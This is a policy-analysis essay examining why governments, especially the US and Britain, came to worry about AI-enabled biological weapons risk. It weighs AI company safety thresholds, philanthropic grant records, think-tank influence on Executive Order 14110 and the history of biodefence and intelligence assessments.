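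Anthropic acted on its own threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. Separate programs called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic described the step as precautionary. It had found that people with access to the model drafted better plans for acquiring a weapon than people with only the internet. The company also said it had learned a great deal from the American and British government institutes that test its models, and that governments know more about attackers' intentions. Anthropic and the two governments were evidently sharing information by then, which makes it harder to tell whose concern prompted the other's.

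The letter that Amodei signed in June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), was addressed to American legislators. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with scientists, former officials and makers of synthetic DNA. They asked for mandatory synthesis screening, including screening of orders for the machines that make DNA, and for suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat even if no single sequence had looked suspicious. They said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, which probably helped to win over Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*.

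American legislators' closeness to the AI companies had brought them plenty of warnings, but by June 2026 Congress had not passed a federal screening law. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a screening bill in February. The bill was still moving slowly through Congress in June, almost three years after Amodei testified at a Senate hearing. *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), the official record of that hearing, lists Klobuchar among the five senators present for his testimony.

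### Six other host countries

The United States is only one case, and it has nearly every factor that could produce concern. Six other countries with notable AI companies provide a better test of whether having such companies produces it.

| Country | Company | Public biological threshold | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind | Yes | Tests models for biological misuse; voluntary screening guidance |
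| France | Mistral | None known | EU law; national evaluation institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None known; its framework concentrates on business uses | AI safety institute with a general remit |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | None known | Official guidance names the risk |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, Naver | None known; Naver has a general framework | Hosted the 2024 summit; AI safety institute |
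| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Yes | Signed the Bletchley Declaration; no large programme known |

Britain is the only country where a company has a public threshold and the government has done sustained work on the risk. The company's location may not explain the government's work. In June 2023 Google DeepMind and two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the British government early access to their models. A government that can negotiate such access does not need a frontier lab in its own country, although having Google DeepMind in London may have made the negotiation easier. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2026 letter calling for an American law, while screening in Britain remained voluntary.

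France's example suggests that having a domestic AI company can also make a government less willing to regulate. In late 2023 French officials resisted binding duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to assess risks including chemical and biological ones. Signatories submit their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so Mistral may have a risk threshold that is not public.

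Staff at Mistral and Cohere also helped to write *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which questions the evidence for the danger. The two companies may therefore have said little about the risk because they doubt it, not because they overlooked it. If so, a frontier lab can just as easily reassure its government about the risk as alarm it.

In the Emirates, the AI company G42 appears to have gone further than the state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes G42's rules, which require stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model reaches the threshold for biological threats. G42 has close American ties, including a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and a company that depends on American partners has good reason to adopt their standards. Its threshold seems to reflect American influence more than local alarm about biological risk.

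South Korea is a less clear case. LG AI Research made four of the country's five notable models in 2025, but it was Naver that published a framework, in 2024. The government's most visible action on the subject was hosting the Seoul summit. It took on that role through diplomacy, and there is no sign that a Korean company had warned officials about biological risk first.

### China and open-weight models

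Chinese developers soon had models comparable to Claude Opus 4, the model that worried Anthropic. In July 2025, two months after its release, Alibaba released a reasoning model from its Qwen3 series with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The Alibaba model scores about 145 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Opus 4 scores about 143. The gap is too small to mean much, and the index measures general ability, not skill in biology. But if capability alone produced alarm, Alibaba had about as much reason for it as Anthropic, and Alibaba is not known to have announced a similar concern.

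Official concern in China grew as Chinese models improved. Epoch AI's count of large Chinese models rose from four at the start of 2023 to about 50 a year later, and the country's standards body named AI-enabled biological risk in September 2024. This is what we would expect if concern depends on where the AI companies are. But China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, so officials might have adopted the concern from abroad during the same period.

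Outside the United States, warnings about biological risk from the AI companies themselves are largely missing. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that many labs there have not committed to the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Labs that release their models openly also have a practical reason not to issue warnings. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without any filter. A company that announced that its open model had crossed a threshold for biological risk would have to explain why it was still giving the model away.

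This reason may soon matter less. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make more money. If Alibaba closes its best models and then publishes biological safeguards, open release was probably what had kept it from publishing them. If it still publishes none, it is more likely that the company sees the risk differently or usually raises such matters with officials in private.

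China therefore counts against the simple explanation that strong models are enough to alarm the government that hosts them. It is still consistent with a narrower explanation, that governments seem to respond most when a company they can easily reach has looked for the danger and reported it. But that doesn't explain why some companies looked and others did not.

### Commercial interest

One possible explanation for the companies' warnings is that they are good for business. A company that describes its product as potentially catastrophic also implies that it is powerful, and compulsory tests would be hardest on small rivals and on developers that release open weights. Anthropic had particular reason to stand out in 2023. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* observed that the company had tried to present itself as a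 more careful alternative to the largest technology companies, while taking around $300 million from Google and relying on Google's data centres.

Anthropic replies that it does not mean to be alarmist. It describes the danger as unlikely but high-impact, and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. It says it focuses on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have already removed some of the material obstacles. Its use of classifiers partly supports this reply, since they cost money to run and sometimes frustrate legitimate users, and a company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without them.

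The 2026 letter is weaker evidence of sincerity because it proposes duties for DNA suppliers, not AI companies. Suppliers signed it too, but many of the largest already screen their orders, and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the measure was "noncontroversial" and that the DNA industry itself had called for it.

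Self-interest and real concern are hard to tell apart here because they often lead companies to support the same policy. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, one company's precautions achieve less if other companies do not take comparable ones. That is a sound safety reason to want rules for everyone, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would give it too.

Companies that play down the risk also have commercial interests. Mistral and Alibaba have both released open-weight models, and they could lose customers under rules designed around closed ones. Commercial interest may help predict which companies speak up about the risk, but it is a poor guide to who is right. The American and British testing institutes reduce the need to rely on companies' claims, because officials there can examine models themselves.

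### A shared circle of experts

The companies may also have taken the concern from specialists who were already advising governments. Amodei's testimony drew on work with biosecurity experts, some of whom had their own access to Congress. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified about the potential harms of AI to another Senate subcommittee in November 2023. In 2020, the center had founded a bipartisan forum on pandemics and health security with members of Congress, which had held more than 20 sessions by the time he testified. Congress would probably have heard about the biological risks of AI without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with less urgency.

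The same people and organisations appear repeatedly. Inglesby and Sandbrink, who now heads a company called BioTrust, signed the 2026 letter, as did the heads of three non-profits, NTI, SecureBio and Sentinel Bio. SecureBio designed the virology test on which, Anthropic reported, Claude overtook leading specialists within a year. Sentinel Bio worked with Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum on a laboratory trial and commissioned Epoch's database of biological models. An official who came across the same warning from a company, from a think tank and in a database might easily have taken it for three separate findings.

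Anthropic can reply that its own results have not always supported the warning. It published a small laboratory pilot that found no evidence that Claude helped. The specialists influenced which tests the company ran and which danger it looked for first, but they did not determine the results.

This influence fits the international pattern better than location does. The most vocal companies worked closely with American and British biosecurity specialists, and neither Mistral nor Alibaba is known to have done so to the same extent. Having such specialists nearby may have mattered more than having a frontier lab. Many of them were working on engineered pandemics years before any company had a language model worth testing, so their funding in those years had to come from outside the AI companies.

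## Grant records and the funding of biosecurity research

Much of that funding came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its biosecurity grants began years before ChatGPT and went overwhelmingly to the United States and Britain, so they could have caused the concern there. But many of the largest recipients already worked on biological threats before receiving grants. The funding is therefore a better explanation for how a small field gained staff and access to officials than for why its members were worried.

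### A decade of grants

By March 2026, Coefficient Giving had made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, according to a copy of its fund page in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Blueprint Biosecurity General Support (2024)*. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) forecast more than $100 million for 2026, almost 40% of that total.

The starting date is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* lists a $300,000 grant to that panel in April 2015, but the entry failed the database's own source check. The first large grant, announced in February 2017, gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years. Open Philanthropy described it as its largest biosecurity grant to date, so smaller ones must have come before.

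The table adds up grants to seven large recipients. It includes only grants confirmed on Open Philanthropy's pages or in the matching records of its partner Good Ventures.

| Recipient | Country | Award years | Confirmed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | United States | 2017–2024 | $51.7 million |
| NTI | United States | 2017–2023 | $25.5 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | United States | 2020–2025 | $14.1 million |
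| RAND | United States | 2023–2024 | $14.0 million, plus $22.0 million for work on AI |
| Council on Strategic Risks | United States | 2020–2024 | $12.4 million |
| SecureBio | United States | 2023–2025 | $8.0 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Britain | 2024 | $5.1 million |

Excluding RAND's AI funding, these seven received about half of the $260 million. The totals are minimums because they omit some grants, such as one made in July 2018 towards a Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) mentions that grant but does not give its amount.

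### The American and British shares

In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed its 25 most recent biosecurity grants, which date from 2023 to March 2025, according to Good Ventures. The money was geographically concentrated, judging by the recipients' home countries.

Four of the 25 recipients were British. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $5,119,246, the Oxford drug company Exscientia $2,300,000, the Foreign Office's conference centre Wilton Park $43,484 and Effective Altruism UK $7,500. Together they received $7,470,230 of the $34,411,258 total, or 21.7%.

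| Country of recipient | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | $26,186,503 | 76.1% |
| Britain | 4 | $7,470,230 | 21.7% |
| South Africa | 1 | $754,525 | 2.2% |

The combined American and British share is 97.8%. The one judgement call was to count Global Shield, an advocacy group that works in several countries, as American. Excluding its $2.32 million lowers the share to 97.6%.

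The choice of grants matters more. The $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND began in May 2023, slightly too early for the list, and including it would raise the American share to 83%. Other money for RAND is not listed under biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023 under risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy added $6 million under the same heading in August 2024. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists another $10 million in September 2025 for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Work on AI-enabled biological risk could fall under either heading, so searching only one will miss some of it.

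Open Philanthropy also funded scientific research outside the United States and Britain, giving $3.55 million to KU Leuven in Belgium for influenza drugs, $1.83 million to the German company Evotec and about $780,000 to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Including these and a related grant to the University of Utah lowers the combined American and British share to 83%. But the money paid for work on viruses and antiviral drugs, and scientists doing that work are unlikely to advise their governments on AI chatbots.

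The records do not give a country for some recipients. Open Philanthropy spent about $2.8 million on biosecurity scholarships for individuals in 2022 and 2023 without listing where they lived. A recipient's address also may not show how international its work is. NTI is in Washington, but the $7.8 million grant it received in 2023 partly funded work to make gene synthesis safer worldwide, and in 2024 it launched IBBIS, a body in Geneva that develops standards for synthesis screening.

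Finally, an American funder will usually know more American applicants than French or Indian ones. The 97.8% figure may partly reflect this preference for domestic applicants rather than a view about where biological risk matters most, though the effect on policy could be the same.

### From a grant to a government office

Grants for training take the longest to have an effect. Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins $1.86 million in 2020 to support four doctoral students for four years each and four master's students for one year each, along with the staff to teach them. It later added $3.9 million for doctoral students heading for careers in biosecurity. A student who began a four-year doctorate in 2020 would have finished in 2024, when governments were recruiting for their new AI safety institutes.

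Research can reach officials sooner, especially if researchers have time to explain it. Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)* records a $19.9 million grant for policy research, the center's communications and advocacy capacity, and a fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy has also paid for fellowships at the Council on Strategic Risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which helped produce the Global Risk Index of biological AI tools, received £4 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy.

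A commission combines research with political standing. According to Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support*, the commission tries to improve American biodefence policy by holding public meetings, publishing reports and approaching people in government. A member of Congress who ignores a think tank's paper might still attend a hearing led by former colleagues.

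Staff also move from funders to the organisations they fund. Jaime Yassif was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity when it gave NTI $6 million in 2017. NTI later hired Yassif and announced the appointment together with a new grant. Such moves are common in a small field, but they make it hard to distinguish the funder's views from the recipient's.

### Funded fellows in Congress

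Grants can also pay for people who work inside government. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had effectively created this non-profit in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay such salaries.

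Three senators who worked on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton, the director of a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI, which it gave $30 million in 2017, and to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was paying.

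Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while saying that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

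Others repeated the story in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. A week after Bordelon's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups working on AI policy, most of them linked to effective altruism.

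Bordelon's evidence of access is good, but little of it concerns biology. The one biosecurity fellow whose work a Senate office described had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focused on a biotechnology commission. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, mainly feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Such talk could distract Congress whether or not language models help people make weapons.

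Zwetsloot's strongest point was that Congress needed the fellows because it had too few technical staff of its own. If so, part of the explanation is American institutions rather than the donor. A grant of $3 million buys much less influence in a country whose ministries have their own specialists or do not let outsiders pay their staff.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Bordelon's next major report, in December 2023, concerned biology more directly because it described RAND's part in drafting Executive Order 14110. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), which summarised the report for subscribers, added that some RAND staff were concerned about the organisation's ties to the funder.

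Senator Ted Cruz raised the matter in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico had found that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contained the reporting duty and the measures on biological risk. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before President Biden signed the order.

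RAND described its role as making initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's executive order. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday presented this as part of its usual work of studying important topics and sharing the results. But an AI researcher whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico's report said RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions instead of helping officials with their own priorities.

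How much the grants influenced the policy depends on who first proposed its biological measures, and neither Cruz's letter nor RAND's replies establish that. If RAND suggested them, the grants helped set the agenda. If White House officials had already decided to act on biology and wanted help with the wording, the grants improved a policy that was coming anyway.

Cruz's best evidence is that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. But Alstott made them only six weeks before the order was signed. He had worked in the Biden White House and may have known what officials were planning, or he may have been recommending measures that many specialists wanted. Cruz was also hostile to the order. He considered it a plan to control speech and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the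 AI companies.

The grants came at about the right time to have influenced the executive order. RAND received $5.5 million for emerging technology in April 2023, $10 million for biosecurity in May and $10.5 million more in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend all of it as he chose. In April Alstott sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to a network of policy groups and said that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it. Hiday told Bordelon that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

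Matheny would have had influence without the grants. He served in the Biden White House until June 2022, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* cites his record there as one reason for the gift. However, his earlier career also depended on the same donor. Before joining the White House, he founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

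Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny brought a colleague from that center, Ben Buchanan, into the White House. The Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) links Buchanan mainly to limits on chip exports to China, not to biology. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The case shows how a funded center could supply officials, but it adds little about biological weapons.

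Before either job, Matheny had worked at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy cites that experience too. He arrived from an intelligence agency with a view of biological threats, so his career is as much evidence that the agencies' framing shaped the concern as that grant money did.

### The evidence in funded papers

A more serious charge is that the grants paid for weak research. *Propaganda or Science*, a late 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, examines GovAI's paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. The essay's author looked up every citation in the paper about biological risk.

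The author looked for evidence of uplift and for evidence that attackers mainly lacked knowledge rather than materials, equipment or practice. If knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model that supplies all the necessary knowledge removes only that much.

The GovAI paper's citations gave its claims weak support. It cited an OpenAI report to show that GPT-4 could redesign harmful compounds, but the compounds in that report were already public online. It also cited Anthropic's summary of more than 150 hours of expert testing, which gave conclusions but no data, and Sandbrink, who had left open whether chatbots teach such subjects better than search engines do. Most of the remaining support traced back to a single experiment from an MIT laboratory, which had no control group. Open Philanthropy later gave the laboratory $264,000.

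This was a fair account of the evidence in 2023, because an experiment without a control group cannot measure uplift, however many papers cite it. The author conceded that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence", but not enough to justify a ban on open models.

The author went further and accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded almost all the papers the essay criticised, of buying research that would reach the same answer whatever the facts. A trial that RAND published in January 2024, while receiving these grants, contradicts this. In it, language models made no statistically significant difference to plans for a biological attack. Levine had also told Bordelon that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe.

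The choice of questions may introduce a subtler bias. In 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for "rule-in" tests of whether AI can help experts make new and dangerous pathogens. Such a test could establish a danger but not rule one out. Researchers who run many of these tests could therefore report every result honestly and still accumulate more evidence for concern than for reassurance. Some of the other projects on Coefficient Giving's list could reduce concern, such as a study of whether biological datasets limit what specialised models can do.

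Other donors have begun to fund such questions. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), researchers in Virginia will examine how well AI test scores predict real ability in the laboratory. If the scores predict it poorly, many published warnings will be less convincing. A second donor makes it easier to publish such a finding, because the researchers do not have to depend on Coefficient Giving for their next grant.

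### Which came first

Before 2022, Open Philanthropy had given at least $62 million to four of the organizations in the first table: Johns Hopkins, NTI, the Bipartisan Commission and the Council on Strategic Risks. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the policy concern followed. This order of events fits the idea that the funding produced the concern.

The early grants funded broader biosecurity work rather than research on language models. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) lists work on serious biological risks, international biosafety standards and how new technologies might reduce or increase the danger. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* mentions the Biological Weapons Convention and talks between governments. The grants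 built a group of people who were ready to ask how any new technology could help an attacker, and they asked this about chatbots when chatbots arrived.

Most of the organisations were older than their grants. The Johns Hopkins center had previously operated under another name, and the 2017 grant to NTI was meant to "expand and sustain" an existing programme. The American government had also spent heavily on biodefence long before 2015. Open Philanthropy chose people who were already worried and gave them money to hire more people. The Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

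More recently, the concern has clearly driven funding. Coefficient Giving (2026) said in its call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum that the problems felt increasingly urgent and that it wanted to "spend more and spend faster as a result". A 2026 grant is therefore poor evidence about why governments acted in 2023.

The timing of British funding fits poorly with the idea that money explains the concern. The £4 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience came in 2024, after the government had published its Biological Security Strategy and founded its AI safety institute. Earlier grants may still have mattered, since Open Philanthropy had paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research at Oxford. Bordelon also reported that researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated British work on regulating advanced AI. That would be influence through people, which is hard to trace in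 grant records.

Outside the United States and Britain, the grant records match the location of institutions better than they match which governments have named the risk in official texts. The EU and China have both named it, although neither China nor any EU country appears among the 25 grants, so a government evidently did not need this funder's money to do so. The EU and China mostly lack the group of institutes and advisers that such grants supported in Washington and London. The absence of grants may not be the reason, because they also lack other things that the American and British governments share, including close intelligence ties with each other.

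The best test of whether funding explains where concern concentrated would be a country that received plenty of money for biosecurity policy but had no frontier lab. Switzerland comes closest, through IBBIS, but organisations go to Geneva to meet diplomats from around the world, not to advise the Swiss government. South Africa's grant went to the University of Pretoria for a study of germ-killing ultraviolet light rather than policy work. *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (Brown Pandemic Center, 2026) describes a newer fellowship that aims to build expertise against biological threats in Africa. If African governments begin to write about AI and biology as its fellows take up senior posts, the case that funding explains the pattern will be stronger.

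### Small sums in a small field

Governments spend far more. Britain's Biological Security Strategy put public spending at about £1.5 billion a year, more than a thousand times the yearly value of the grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In the United States, Congress gave $820 million for 2023 to Project BioShield, a single programme that buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. That was about three times the total Coefficient Giving had granted for biosecurity by March 2026.

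The comparison understates the influence of private money because governments and private funders pay for different things. Government budgets go largely on vaccines, stockpiles, laboratories and the staff to run them. Officials who manage a stockpile of anthrax vaccine have little reason to study what information a chatbot can provide. A private grant can pay someone to spend two years studying a danger that no department is responsible for, and then to explain it to interested officials.

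The field is also very small. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a biosecurity programme with Coefficient Giving's support, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide who work full-time on preventing catastrophes from engineered pathogens. Coefficient Giving's planned spending for 2026 comes to at least $500,000 for each of them, though the count uses a narrow definition and much of the money will go on equipment such as air filters and protective masks. Even so, one donor's research preferences can affect what most specialists work on in a field this small.

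Future grants may depend on AI companies. Stan (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026) expects the next wave of money for AI safety to come from two stock-market listings. Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving has since promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Both decisions make private greed a less likely motive. But if the wealth of American AI companies pays for the next generation of biosecurity specialists, it will become much harder to tell whether money or location explains where concern is concentrated.

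## Intelligence assessments and the history of biodefence

When Open Philanthropy began to fund biosecurity, American officials had already worried for two decades that a small group, or one person, could use new technology to carry out a biological attack that had once required a state. British intelligence had supplied some of the early evidence behind that worry. This history helps to explain why both governments took AI-enabled biological risk seriously so quickly, but it does not show that the concern began with their intelligence agencies. In their recent public assessments, the American agencies barely connect AI with biology. Canada and Australia, which share intelligence with both countries, have done much less about the risk.

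### Soviet defectors

Britain and the United States once developed biological weapons. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the American wartime programme at about 4,500 staff and $60 million, close to 3% of the cost of the atomic bomb project. Canada provided a test site in Alberta. The three countries kept sharing research after the war, and Australia joined them in the 1960s. Britain gave up its offensive work in the 1950s and President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but both governments kept laboratories to study defences.

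The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument lasted until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

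Two defectors described the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to Paris. He told British officials about work on antibiotic-resistant plague and said the programme was far larger than Western agencies had assumed. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites together in January 1991. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave American officials a fuller account. Specialists later doubted some of Alibek's most dramatic claims, such as work on a virus combining smallpox and Ebola, but accepted that the programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

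Officials could draw two lessons from this. Western agencies had misjudged an enormous programme for more than a decade, so a lack of evidence was poor reassurance. The Soviet collapse had also left thousands of weapons scientists short of money, and some might sell their skills to a poorer state or a terrorist group. Even then, the terrorists would have depended on state-trained experts.

### Anthrax letters and American spending

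In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Senator Sam Nunn held hearings about the cult that autumn, and the next year he sponsored a law that paid to train emergency workers in 120 American cities for chemical and biological attacks. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel in which a lone attacker releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials how realistic it was.

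Two of Open Philanthropy's largest later grantees, NTI and the Johns Hopkins center, date from this period. Nunn co-founded NTI in 2001. That June, the Johns Hopkins center, under its earlier name, helped run Dark Winter, an exercise in which terrorists attacked American cities with smallpox and Nunn played the president. People working on biodefence therefore already pictured the attacker as a terrorist before the anthrax letters.

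Those letters, posted to news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. Counts of federal spending on civilian biodefence differ in what they include, but they show a rise from well under $1 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to more than $7 billion in 2005. About $2.5 billion of the 2005 figure was an advance for Project BioShield, so the lasting increase was smaller. It was still large enough to change scientists' careers, and in 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that biodefence was taking money from other research on bacteria.

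The anthrax letters are a poor example of an amateur attack. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime anthrax researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had rare skills and access to one of the best-equipped anthrax laboratories in the world. But the policy response focused on terrorists in general, and few officials concluded that the main danger came from their own specialists.

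### From cheap DNA to AI

Advances in biology made small groups seem more dangerous. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA bought by mail. In November 2003 the CIA released a short paper, based on a discussion with life scientists, warning that engineered agents could be worse than any known disease. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress forecast that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. The forecast was conditional, so this does not prove the commission wrong, but officials had little reason to treat similar later forecasts as precise.

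The intelligence agencies also paid for research. In 2017 IARPA, then under Jason Matheny, began funding software to judge whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence might be dangerous. This is good evidence for the threat-framing explanation, because an intelligence agency was funding work on computing and biological weapons five years before ChatGPT. But the project was meant to help defenders screen DNA and had nothing to do with chatbots advising novices.

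CSIS argues from a series of historical cases that the barriers to biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. The table gives CSIS's staff numbers and costs and adds the outcome of each case.

| Case | People | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American programme, Second World War | About 4,500 | $60 million | Developed weapons but did not use them |
| Japanese programme, Second World War | About 3,000 | Not given | Killed many Chinese civilians and prisoners |
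| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | Fewer than two dozen technical members | Millions of dollars | Biological attacks failed |
| Horsepox synthesis, Canada, 2017 | Two scientists, using a commercial DNA supplier | $100,000 | Recreated a virus for vaccine research |

The costs fall steeply, but the outcomes are not comparable. Aum failed, and the horsepox team were experienced virologists who did not need to produce, store or spread a weapon. The series shows that some steps became much cheaper, but not that the cost of a working weapon fell from $60 million to $100,000.

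AI then became the next step in the series. According to CSIS, it threatens to "reduce the number of experts needed to develop bioweapons further still", and could put such weapons within reach of "evil morons" as well as evil geniuses. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with the same reasoning. It says that capabilities "once limited to state-sponsored programs" are increasingly available to new actors, and lists AI alongside cheaper DNA and laboratory automation.

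Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and her colleagues modelled their project on work to secure Soviet nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. They name Matheny among their core advisers and thank Ben Buchanan, who also worked in the Biden White House. The framing has passed from one technology to the next partly because many of the same people have applied it.

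### American assessments of AI

The *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* gives little sign that U.S. intelligence agencies led the concern about AI-enabled biological risk. The unclassified version of this report to Congress, published in February 2024, listed "new chemical weapons" among the possible unintended consequences of AI. Its paragraph on biological weapons mentioned synthetic biology and genome editing but not AI. The agencies also expected terrorists to remain interested in attacks with chemical, biological and radioactive materials, but did not suggest that AI would help.

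Taylor (2024), writing for the American Institute of Physics, read that edition more broadly, as a warning that AI and biotechnology could expand access to weapons of mass destruction. This fairly reflects its overall tone, since the agencies did expect the two technologies to combine in dangerous ways. But that expectation is much less specific than the claim that a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen.

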